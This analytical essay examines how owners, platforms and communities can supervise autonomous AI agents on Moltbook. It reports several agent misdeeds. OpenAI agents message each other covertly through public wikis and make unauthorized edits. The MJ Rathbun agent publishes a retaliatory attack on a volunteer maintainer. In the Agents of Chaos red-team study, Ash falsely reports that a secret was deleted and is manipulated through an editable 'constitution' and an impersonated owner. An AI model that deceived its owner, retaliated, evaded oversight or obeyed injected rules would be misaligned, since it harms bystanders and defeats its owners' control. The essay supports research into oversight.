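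Mitchell and colleagues reviewed how companies and researchers describe agents, and considered how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. Some benefits grow because a more autonomous agent can do more with less guidance, but so do the risks to privacy, safety and security. Up to the fourth level of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for example, block contact with third parties. At the fifth level, the agent can cause breaches that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in moving to the fifth level, and prefer semi-autonomous systems that people can override.

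They give the example of a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. They also consider the hope that fully autonomous AI might help with problems such as climate change and hunger, but argue that humans should keep some control even then.

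The paper makes a careful argument about kinds of risk but does not measure how often any of them leads to harm. Its definition also only partly fits Moltbook. A default OpenClaw agent can write a script and run it with its owner's privileges, which puts it at or very near the top level. The same agent would be acceptable under the definition if it were confined to reading and posting, although it could still publish an attack on a stranger.

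The best-known warnings about Moltbook came in its first week. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had praised the site enthusiastically. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that after trying such agents, he called the site "a dumpster fire" and advised people not to run them on their own computers. He had used an isolated machine, and said that "even then I was scared." The AI critic Gary Marcus described OpenClaw as "basically a weaponized aerosol" and feared that an infected machine could expose any password typed on it.

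Both advised people to stay away, which is much weaker than a ban, and both were mainly concerned about the owner's own computer and data. A warning can work against that kind of harm because the person who heeds it benefits. Such a warning gives owners much less reason to worry about what their agents do to others.

### The bans of 2026

The strictest bans have come from volunteer communities, which have to handle the extra work created by other people's agents. Godot (2026), the project behind a free game engine, now automatically bans autonomous agents from its GitHub repository. It also requires newcomers with three or fewer accepted contributions to get permission before proposing new features. The project says it introduced the policy because reviewers need to feel that their time is well spent.

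Other communities have chosen different rules, several of which Hackaday's *Godot's New Contributing Policy Adds Barriers For AI Slop* (2026) compares.

| Community | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Godot (game engine) | No autonomous agents and no substantial AI-written code |
| NetBSD (operating system) | Treats code from language models as tainted, partly over licensing |
| Mesa (graphics software) | Contributors must understand the code they submit |
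| Linux kernel | AI help is allowed if declared, and the human contributor answers for it |
| Wikipedia | No AI-generated or AI-rewritten articles; copy-editing and translation are allowed |
| r/opensource (Reddit forum) | No projects that use AI, are made by AI or are intended for AI |

Wikipedia's editors approved their rule by 40 votes to 2, shortly after the TomWikiAssist affair. One editor told reporters that the mood had shifted from "cautious optimism" to "genuine worry," according to Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to 'generate or rewrite' articles* (2026).

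A project can also refuse contributions from strangers. GitHub now lets projects turn off outside contributions or accept them only from invited people. Hackaday's *What About The Droid Attack On The Repos?* (2026) points out that an ordinary user with no connection to the project can then no longer fix a bug in it.

Governments could restrict agents more broadly, but Hammond and colleagues doubt this would work well. An agent released as open-source software, such as OpenClaw, is hard to control, and the people and computers involved are spread over many jurisdictions.

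### Whether a ban can be enforced

Enforcing a ban on agents requires recognizing them. The project behind Bevy, another open-source game engine, voted to prohibit all AI-generated contributions and later reported that it "could not fairly and reliably enforce" the rule. Its maintainers could sometimes detect AI-written prose, but they rarely had enough evidence to act.

The moderators of r/opensource had the same difficulty in October 2026. Help Net Security's *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (2026) reports that one of them conceded there was no "objective" way to apply the new rules. Because the moderators could not tell AI-written English from AI-translated English, they told people who do not speak English to find another community. They also required each project to have several contributors, which shut out a developer who had maintained a package alone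 for nine years without using AI. Tom's Hardware's *Reddit's r/opensource bans AI-made and AI-focused projects, also bans non-English speakers* reports that a user founded a rival forum within days.

Bans are also easiest to apply to agents that are open about what they are. TomWikiAssist disclosed its use of AI on its user page and, when editors asked, admitted that it had no approval. An owner who wanted to avoid a block could tell an agent to do neither. Even with TomWikiAssist, it was hard to tell the agent's actions from Jacobs's. The agent published angry blog posts about its treatment, and Jacobs later said he "might have suggested" it write about the experience.

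Rules also did not keep out agents run by a large company. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, said that OpenAI agents had taken unauthorized actions on its platforms, including edits (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*). Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) adds that general readers could not see the edited pages and that the foundation found no evidence that systems or data had been compromised.

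Bans still have some use. Godot's automatic ban presumably stops the crudest agents, and a clear rule lets volunteers reject a submission without arguing about it. For communities that know their contributors, I think Linux's approach is more promising because it needs no test for AI. It holds a named person responsible for the work, whoever or whatever wrote it. Responsibility still falls on the owner, but others can find that owner.

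### What public forums reveal

Another argument against exclusion is that people can learn from agents that meet in public. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who called the site the first "agent ecology" to combine scale with "the messiness of the real world." Laboratory simulations lack that messiness, and Hammond and colleagues ask for studies of how well such simulations match real use. If Moltbook closed, some of its agents would probably keep talking in private channels where researchers could not observe them.

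The strongest support for this reply is an incident on public wikis, where agents were not supposed to meet. In September 2026, four researchers reported that OpenAI agents working on a web research test had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on these wikis (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). Outsiders could find the messages because the pages were public. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it (Fortune, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

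That is good evidence that outsiders need their own way to see what agents do, since whoever holds the fullest records may not want to share them. It is weaker evidence for tolerating agents on open platforms, because the agents had used the wiki in spring and the public record led to their discovery months too late to stop them. The researchers themselves concluded that swarms of agents are harder to watch and to switch off than a single system, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. Moltbook is not fully public either, since the database left unsecured in its first days also held thousands of private messages between agents.

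### Four questions of fact

Much of this disagreement is about values, such as how much privacy to give up for safety. But each view also depends on facts, four of which matter most.

If people order or write most of the agents' posts on Moltbook, the site offers little evidence about how agents act without human direction, and the people to supervise are those giving the orders.

If owners can notice and stop trouble from their agents in time, with tools they would actually use, the case for leaving supervision to them is strong, at least where they have reason to care.

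A diligent owner can find harm if it usually shows in one agent's record. But if it appears only when someone compares several agents, a party that can see all their records has to do the monitoring.

Can an agent be traced to a responsible person? Liability and the Linux kind of rule both depend on the answer.

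## How much agents on Moltbook do without human direction

Arguments about supervision mostly assume that agents decide what to post on Moltbook. If people tell their agents what to post, the problem is one of anonymous people speaking through software, which forums have dealt with for decades, and the obvious remedy is to find those people. Such posts would also be weak evidence about supervision, because an owner who dictates a post already knows what it says. But if agents write most posts while nobody is watching, Moltbook is good evidence of what unwatched agents do.

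Owners direct their agents to varying degrees. An owner can dictate the exact words of a post, choose the subject and leave the words to the agent, tell the agent only to take part, or install it and forget about it. In February 2026, a reporter chose the subject for The Star's *What do AI chatbots discuss among themselves* (2026). She told her agent, EveMolty, to read through Moltbook and then ask other bots how they use a social network of their own. One of EveMolty's posts was titled "Telemetry or Trust Theater? Show Your Agent Infrastructure Receipts."

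Readers of Moltbook cannot tell whether an agent is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot see the instructions that configure each agent. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) could not determine which of the three applied to a given agent, even after covering 61 days of activity.

### People posing as agents

In Moltbook's first days, a person could post there without having an agent. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that the site's unsecured database let anyone take over any agent and post whatever they wanted. According to Fortune (2026), Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz obtained credentials that would have let him pose as any agent, and nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or a person. Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social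 network, and it's worrying experts* reports that some people claim to have posed as bots to write viral posts, including those that founded Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion that made international news.

Moltbook reset every agent's login after the leak, but owners never needed the leak to write their agents' posts. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* points out that an owner can give an OpenClaw agent the exact wording of a post, and the agent will publish it immediately. The owner can also schedule such posts at regular intervals.

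People could write posts themselves, and some probably did, but we can't tell from this how many. Roytburg (2026) reported that the vast majority of the agents were "not autonomous at all," because each owner controlled 88 of them on average. If anything, that ratio suggests less human direction, since someone with 88 agents has less time to direct each one than someone with a single agent.

### What the timing of posts can show

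*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) uses the timing of agents' posts to estimate how much humans direct them. Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents from the site's first 14 days. At the start of that period, Moltbook instructed agents to visit at intervals of four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent running on its automatic schedule would post at fairly even intervals, whereas one prompted by a person would post at irregular times.

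The coefficient of variation measures how evenly an author's posts are spaced. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. If the gaps are 4, 4.2, 3.8 and 4 hours, the mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.14 hours, so the coefficient is about 0.04. If the gaps are 0.2, 0.3, 1.5 and 22 hours, the mean is 6 hours and the standard deviation is about 9.25 hours, so the coefficient is about 1.5. Posting at random moments would give a coefficient of about 1, so a coefficient well above 1 means bursts of posts with long silences between them.

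Li left out comments, because an agent may answer a mention at any time. Li also excluded authors with fewer than five posts, which left 9,838 authors. Of these, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li labels autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li labels human-influenced. The other 29.9% fell in between. The abstract gives these as shares of "active agents," but 82% of the authors in the data posted too rarely to classify, so the human-influenced group is just under 10% of all authors.

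Li also looked for the first account to mention each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous, and none was a clearly regular poster. Irregular posters were the first to mention consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion, and an account in the middle range posted the first anti-human manifesto. Li could not classify the accounts behind the other two themes from their timing. This result is weaker than it sounds because only about 15% of the accounts Li could classify were regular posters. Four of those accounts picked at random would have about an even chance of including no regular poster (0.847 to the fourth power is 0.51).

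Irregular posting also does not mean that a person was typing. Li traces the consciousness theme to a January 28 post about error correction and finds the post consistent with careful human composition. From Li's description, the post appears to be by an agent called Dominus. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosophical study of Moltbook agents, shows that Dominus posted a 601-character comment that same night, 0.43 seconds after its previous one, which is faster than a person can type. The timing does not show whether Dominus's owner had told it to think about consciousness.

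### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on. Other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language and the kind of X account behind an agent, showed no relation to timing. Li concludes that timing and these other signs capture different aspects of human involvement. But Li would also have found no relation if timing had little to do with human involvement, so the main evidence for the method comes from an accident.

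Moltbook went offline after the database leak, for about 44 hours by Li's account, and reopened on February 3. The site had reset the logins, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li treats this as a natural experiment, an unplanned event that separates two groups much as a researcher might. An owner who was busy prompting an agent would notice at once that it could not post, while one who had left the agent to its heartbeat might not notice for days. Irregular posters did return first, making up 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours.

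Li compares that figure with an overall share of 36.9%, but elsewhere gives the overall share as 54.8%. Only 54.8% matches the paper's counts (5,387 of 9,838), and 36.9% may be left over from an earlier version that covered ten days. Irregular posters were overrepresented among those who came back early, compared with either share.

A more serious problem is that returning after the shutdown may itself have made an author look irregular. Suppose an agent posts every four hours for three days, stops for 44 hours, and then posts every four hours for a week. It scores about 1.1, so Li's method labels it human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but does not mention removing the gap left by the shutdown. If that gap stayed in, it raised the scores of all authors who posted both before and after the shutdown, and only those authors.

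The paper is also inconsistent about the shutdown. The start and end times it gives are nearly 68 hours apart, and both Li's data and Lewis's include activity on February 2, when the site was supposedly offline. The paper also contradicts itself about how regular agents returned. Li writes in one passage that they came back late because their owners had to log them in, but in another that regular posters made up 47.9% of authors in the days after the restart because heartbeat-driven agents needed no reconfiguration. Li finished the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

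Li classed 629 authors as regular in the first ten days, and 474 of them (75.4%) posted nothing in the rest of the record. This seems relevant to supervision, but it doesn't show whether owners were watching their agents. An owner who failed to notice that an agent had lost access would leave the same record as one who grew bored, or one who read about the leak and withdrew. Li gives no matching figure for irregular posters. The first ten days also ran until February 5, so some of the 474 may have returned after the shutdown and then left.

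Most of these departures probably happened because owners lost interest. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, followed the site for 40 days and found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had gone silent before the period ended. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) describes a burst of activity at launch followed by a slow decline. But an owner who loses interest in an agent may not switch it off. Resetting the logins kept these agents from posting on Moltbook, but it did not stop them from running on their owners' computers.

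### How the method can mislead

The table applies Li's measure to six invented agents. It gives the wrong answer for four of them.

| Posting pattern | Who decides what to post | Coefficient | Li's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| About every 4 hours, unattended | Agent | 0.04 | Autonomous |
| Five posts, prompted by the owner at odd moments | Owner | 1.5 | Human-influenced |
| Dictated posts, scheduled once an hour | Owner | 0 | Autonomous |
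| Every half hour for 20 posts a day, on a laptop that is off at night | Agent | 2.5 | Human-influenced |
| Every 4 hours for five days, then every half hour for five days | Agent | 1.2 | Human-influenced |
| Every 4 hours for ten days, with a 44-hour outage | Agent | 1.1 | Human-influenced |

The switch from four hours to half an hour is plausible. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that Moltbook changed its recommended schedule in this way on February 5, in the middle of the period Li studied.

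Lewis, replying to Li, lists other causes of irregular timing that don't involve a human author. An agent may wake because another agent mentioned it, retry after hitting a posting limit, or stop because its owner has run out of model credit. It may also visit the site and decide not to post. Lewis concludes that regular timing can prove automation but irregular timing is only weak evidence of a human author. Wang et al. (2026) report in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* that Eziz (2026) found even the four-hour rhythm did not show up reliably in actual posting.

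In the field study of 13 OpenClaw agents, Wilson and colleagues scheduled their agents to run every 20 minutes, but had to restart some sessions by hand, sometimes at a different frequency, when the server ran short of resources or Moltbook's limits got in the way. An outsider who saw only the timestamps might infer that a person was interfering. The researchers did intervene in the schedule, but they didn't change what the agents were told to write.

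Irregular timing is normal for software among very active accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of their study. Half of one agent's 58,995 actions came within 0.012 seconds of the previous one. These figures show that bursts and silences can come from a program working through a batch, but they do not directly refute Li's numbers because they include comments, which Li left out.

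The share of agents flagged as human-influenced depends heavily on the test. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* applied Li's threshold to its own sample and flagged 2,142 agents. Its second test flagged 942 agents that showed at least three of four signs of a human schedule: few posts overnight, silences of more than 12 hours, very uneven posting hours, and posting almost only on weekends. The study reports these as 20.1% and 8.8% of all its agents, but most agents had posted too little to test. Among the roughly 4,200 with enough posts, Li's threshold flags about half and the four-sign test about 22%.

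Li's work is decent evidence that most of the frequent posters were not posting on an uninterrupted timer. Together with accounts from people who say they posed as bots, it also makes it likely that humans were involved in some of the most famous posts. But neither Li nor anyone else has shown that people directed most of what appeared on Moltbook.

### The accounts that never stop posting

Mass-posting accounts are undoubtedly automated, but automation does not show that they act without human direction. In the first ten days of Li's data, four accounts wrote 32.4% of all the comments collected, and they posted nearly all of theirs on February 5. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Li attributes this to one operator running a script, although the comments were more varied than that would suggest. The four accounts' share fell to 0.5%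 after the platform intervened. *When Agents Talk* describes two other campaigns that published thousands of posts in bursts, peaking at about 5,000 in one minute. Posting that fast requires automation, but a person almost certainly decided to flood the site.

Posting on Moltbook has become more concentrated in a few accounts since the site's early weeks. *Moltbook* (2026), an analysis published on October 2 by the Brazilian business magazine Exame, covers 24,538 posts and 74,599 comments. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, whereas the ten most active accounts wrote 6% during the viral phase. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one account wrote 6,384 posts in a separate 15-day sample, or about 425 a day.

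Three of the accounts Exame examined posted at very regular intervals of about three minutes, although Moltbook's public limit is one post every 30 minutes. Li's measure would label them autonomous. Exame concludes more narrowly that regular timing helps identify automation but does not prove who wrote a post or whether the agent acted independently. An operator can choose a subject once and let the software write about it hundreds of times a day.

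Exame also found 651 comments that seemed to contain leaked instructions or drafts. Some began by noting that the user wanted a short, genuine comment. These are rare evidence of how agents produce their comments, but they don't show who wrote the instructions, which could as easily have come from an owner's standing prompt as from a new command.

The subjects of posts have also changed. Posts with terms related to consciousness fell from 5.4% of the early sample to 1.1% of the recent one, and references to Crustafarianism fell from 16.7% to 0.7%, while posts about engineering and security grew. This fits Li's view that people had kept the spectacular themes going. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a handful of prolific accounts now dominate the site and happen to post about engineering. Either way, monitoring the ten accounts that write half the posts is much less work than monitoring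 millions of registered agents, as long as someone can find out who runs those ten.

### Influence without supervision

An owner whose choices affect what an agent writes has influence over it, but is not necessarily supervising it. *When Agents Talk* uses "delegated agency" for the common arrangement in which a person writes the files that set an agent's character and posting rules, and software carries them out. The agent keeps posting and replying after its owner stops paying attention, and the results may be outside any single person's control.

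Agents also take direction from Moltbook, not only from their owners. Moltbook instructs them to fetch a checklist from its server every 30 minutes and follow it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents mostly ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until Moltbook made it an explicit step in that checklist. A few people at the company can therefore change what thousands of agents do without any decision by the owners.

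People other than an agent's owner can also direct it. Zenity Labs published posts designed to make agents open a harmless link, and within a week the link received visits from over 1,000 unique internet addresses in more than 70 countries. This is only a rough count of agents, since an address is not the same as an agent, but it seems unlikely that so many owners told their agents to open the link.

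*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* provides the best evidence that an owner can influence an agent without supervising it. It found that agents resembled their owners, even when the agents had no public bio on Moltbook. It also found that 34.6% of the agents published personal information about their owners that was not in their public profiles, including details of their jobs, health and finances. Agents that resembled their owners more closely were slightly more likely to do so. It is unlikely that a third of the owners read and approved such posts in advance, though some may not have minded them.

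Even if people shape most agents, owners may not have them under control, and an owner may still be responsible for a post that a program wrote. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a laboratory study of OpenClaw agents, found that most seemingly autonomous actions still involved a person, if only to restart a job. On Moltbook, that person may do no more than keep the agent running. Matt Schlicht, the site's founder, gave his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, the job of setting up and running Moltbook. He then told NBC News, "I have no idea what he's doing," according to Science News Explores.

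## Whether an owner can keep up with an agent

Schlicht may never have tried to find out what his agent was doing. An owner who wants to know could read everything the agent does. OpenClaw's default heartbeat wakes an agent every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, so at one minute of reading per waking, the owner would need 48 minutes a day. Someone with 88 agents, the average in Moltbook's leaked records, would need about 70 hours a day.

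### What the estimate depends on

The figure of one minute is about right if the owner reads only what the agent writes. In the field study by Wilson and colleagues, the control agent averaged 92 words per post or comment and was instructed to comment on three posts per visit. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so three comments take a little over a minute to read.

But an owner often cannot judge a comment without seeing what it replies to. If the 25 newest posts are about as long as the control agent's, they add 2,300 words, or roughly ten minutes of reading, to each visit. The owner of a single agent would then have to read for almost nine hours a day.

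| What the owner reads each day | One agent | 88 agents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own words at every waking (1 minute each) | 48 minutes | 70 hours |
| The same, with an hourly heartbeat | 24 minutes | 35 hours |
| The agent's own words and the posts it read, at every waking (11 minutes each) | 8.8 hours | 774 hours |
| A random tenth of the wakings (1 minute each) | 5 minutes | 7 hours |
| One summary per agent (1 minute each) | 1 minute | 88 minutes |

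The estimate also assumes that the agent does something every time it wakes. If it finds nothing to do three times out of four, the owner has a quarter as much to read.

Sampling finds habits more reliably than single events. An owner who reads a random tenth of an agent's wakings has a 10% chance of seeing any particular bad post. If the agent keeps doing the same bad thing, the chance of having seen it at least once passes 50% after seven occurrences and 90% after 22. Sampling would probably reveal that an agent had become rude, but would probably miss a password it leaked once.

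Summaries save the most time and are the only option in the table that makes supervising 88 agents remotely practical. However, the owner then depends on the summary's author, which is usually the agent itself.

An owner who reads the record once a day sees posts an average of 12 hours after they go up.

### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the popular Python charting library Matplotlib, after he rejected the agent's code. Shambaugh documented the case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog.

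The agent had proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent in three places. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, and Shambaugh had written up this particular task to give beginners an easy way into the project. He had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to do it himself. He closed the agent's submission. (The maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.)

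The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It linked to the post in the discussion of its code and told him to "judge the code, not the coder," as Willison (2026) recorded at the time. The agent wrote in *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) that it had gone from submitting the code to a "full-on public battle" in two hours.

Shambaugh collected the agent's GitHub activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. The agent later published an apology, but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

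The owner came forward anonymously about a week after the attack, in a statement quoted on The Shamblog. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. They had run it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected their personal data but not the people the agent dealt with. They had also switched between models from several providers, so no provider could see everything the agent did.

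The owner had told the agent to schedule its own reminders to check for mentions, find projects, submit code and respond to comments. They described their part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision." When the agent told them about a comment on its code, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me." They said they did not read the attack before the agent published it. After the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to act more professionally but did not shut it down. It ran for six more days after the attack. The owner apologized to Shambaugh, but according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, it remains unclear why the agent was left running for those six days.

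Meanwhile, the damage spread to places where the owner could not undo it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. Ars Technica published an article about the affair that included AI-fabricated quotations from him, and had to retract it.

### Whether the owner ordered the attack

The case is evidence about supervision only if the agent wrote the attack without being told to. Shambaugh considered three explanations and estimated how likely each was.

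| Explanation | Odds | Shambaugh's evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without direction | 75% | It researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could by hand, in a style unlike the owner's. Its personality file fits the behavior. It apologized and attacked nobody else. The owner denies directing it and did eventually come forward. |
| The owner ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The owner is anonymous, may have invented the whole account, and could have sent the agent messages throughout the 59 hours. They waited six days and may have wanted attention. |
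| A person posed as an agent | 5% | Nobody had seen an agent do this before. A study had suggested that people were behind about 54% of Moltbook activity. |

The speed of the writing and the 59 hours without a break are good evidence against the last explanation. The Moltbook figure adds little, because it is only the share of authors who Li found posted at irregular times.

It is much harder to tell whether an agent was directed, because a single sentence from the owner could have started the attack. Much of the evidence is the owner's own statement, which is unclear. One line says that they "did tell it what to say," although the denials around it suggest that a "not" is missing. Shambaugh's 75% is a reasonable judgment by someone who looked closely, but it was not calculated.

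### What the owner could not see, and what they did not read

If the owner's account is true, even diligent reading of the agent's record could not have prevented the attack. The agent published without showing anyone a draft, and the quarrel lasted only about two hours, so the owner could have been asleep throughout. Nobody can watch an agent continuously for 59 hours. The owner also could not easily have predicted the attack from the agent's instructions, which told it not to be an "asshole" and never mentioned retaliation.

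The owner could have seen most of what went wrong afterward. They had told the agent to keep a blog so that they could follow its work without getting messages. The agent published the attack on that blog in plain English, and it would have taken about five minutes to read. The agent had also been reporting comments to its owner, who told it to stop asking. Once the agent passed on the negative feedback, the owner knew that something had gone wrong and could have shut down the virtual machine.

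An owner who read the blog once a day would have found the attack within 24 hours and could have taken it down. An owner who approved each post could have stopped it before it was published, and would have had only a few posts to read. So this case is weak evidence that attentive owners cannot keep up, but much better evidence that an owner may not try, especially when the person harmed is a stranger.

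### When the agent's own report is wrong

MJ Rathbun's owner kept informed by asking short questions, such as "what code did you fix?" Many busy owners will presumably do the same. This works only if the agent answers accurately, and several of the agents' answers in *Agents of Chaos* were inaccurate.

For two weeks in early 2026, 20 AI researchers tried to make a group of OpenClaw agents fail. Four of the six named agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and the other two (Doug and Mira) ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave the agents email accounts, access to Discord, and permission to run any command on their own virtual machines. They then impersonated owners, planted instructions and applied emotional pressure. They describe eleven cases in which these tactics exposed a weakness and five in which the agents withstood an attack.

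The clearest false report came after a researcher who did not own Ash told it a secret by email and asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher approved a more drastic step, Ash wiped its local email setup, which cut off its own access to email, and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The next day, when the owner asked Ash to summarize events and post about them, it wrote on Moltbook that "Nuclear options work." An owner who compared the agent's report with its public posts would have found the same mistake in both.

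Other reports were accurate but left out what the owner most needed to know. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file, it started two background programs with no stopping point and announced "Setup Complete!" When a researcher asked Jarvis for all the emails from a 12-hour period, it listed six, then 18 when asked to check again.

The agent also made some promises it could not keep. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding in a conversation, but it replied whenever someone new addressed it, because it had no way to mute incoming messages.

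An owner may not notice such problems from the bill either. Researchers told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, less than a single heartbeat can use when it loads the agent's full history.

An owner can guard against false reports by directly checking what the agent reported on, such as the mailbox or the list of running programs. The session transcript also helps because it contains the commands the agent ran. But these checks take time, and owners rely on the agent's summary to save time.

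Even an owner who is watching can misunderstand what they see. Before the nine-day experiment, one owner saw two agents replying to each other over and over, panicked, and quickly took Flux down. The owner did not realize that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

The researchers wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not measure how often they do. Most of their tests were hostile, and newer models may report their work more accurately. But Ash's false report about the email came from a missing tool, a problem any home user might have.

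### When an agent changes its own instructions

An owner also needs to know what instructions the agent is following. In the *Agents of Chaos* setup, agents could rewrite all of their instruction files, including their operating rules. The wording of OpenClaw's default personality file encouraged this by describing the file to the agent as "yours to evolve."

MJ Rathbun's personality file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech." Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others read like AI writing. The owner did not know when those two instructions were added or changed. The owner also said the agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on, where it could have picked up ideas from other agents.

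Shambaugh thinks the owner most likely wrote several provocative lines and the agent added or edited others. He had asked for the file's history, which could have settled the question, but the owner published only the final version. The copy the agent posted on its blog lacked the last several lines.

A rule in the file required the agent to inform its owner of any change, but this relies on the agent to report on itself. A version history is safer. It saves each edit with the date and shows which lines changed, so an owner could review a day's edits in a minute or two. For their field study, Wilson and colleagues locked the personality files.

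Neither measure would have been enough to stop one of the attacks in *Agents of Chaos*. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub, where the researcher could edit it at any time. He added invented holidays on which Ash was supposed to behave in particular ways. When reminded of one holiday, Ash tried to trick other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server after the researcher added a list of banned members, and it shared the link with another agent without being asked.

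An owner who read Ash's memory file every day would have seen the same link each time, even as the rules on the linked page changed. To prevent this, the owner would have to copy the page's text into the agent's own folder, or forbid the agent to take rules from pages that strangers can edit.

### Agents that wait for instructions

*Agents of Chaos* also reports that humans initiated most of the agents' actions and provided most of the high-level direction, which makes the owner's job look easier. The agents could have used heartbeats and scheduled jobs to pursue a goal over several days, but they rarely did so and tended to ask for detailed instructions instead. Even Ash, whose owner had told it to act autonomously, behaved this way.

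Part of the reason may be that scheduled jobs often failed to run during the study. The researchers installed a better version of OpenClaw partway through, on February 10, but even after this repair they did not see agents pursue goals in this way without explicit instructions.

If most agents behave like this, many of the 48 daily wakings produce nothing to read, and the 70-hour figure is far too high. The agents that need attention are those whose owners have set them up to work alone. MJ Rathbun was one of these, since its owner had told it to create reminders for "almost everything" and to manage them itself. Setting up an agent this way gives the owner more to supervise, but it may also indicate that the owner does not want to supervise it.

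Owners could also regain control easily when they stepped in. One researcher spent over an hour pressing the agent Ash to leave its Discord server as amends for a breach of privacy, and Ash agreed. Then its owner said that the server belonged to Ash, and Ash answered, "Understood. I'll stay." However, Ash could not always tell who its owner was. When a researcher changed his display name to the owner's and opened a new private channel, Ash obeyed him and deleted its own memory and personality files.

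### How closely people review an agent's work

The best figures on how people respond when an agent asks for approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

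The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic does not mention randomizing the timing of these commands, so part of the decline may be because people who click quickly reach the 50th request sooner. The testers also had less at stake than owners do, since they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to make the automated check the default.

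People did much better in Yan's simulation, where those who judged each action separately stopped about 60% of the overreach. But more than a third of the simulated actions were bad, and participants did not need to understand code. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among many good ones, and a real owner's task is probably closer to that, because most of what an agent does is harmless.

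The form of the request seems to matter too. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to understand than a line of code, and people expect to have opinions about it. A Moltbook agent could therefore ask its owner each morning to approve a short plan of what it will discuss and where, instead of sending 144 separate drafts. The owner would still miss a bad comment that fit the plan.

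Many Claude Code users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the program to stop asking about commands.

Owners who approve fewer of an agent's actions may still pay attention to it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, rather than approving every action. In *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder says that experienced users "don't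 intervene much more often." Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still didn't interrupt about 91% of turns.

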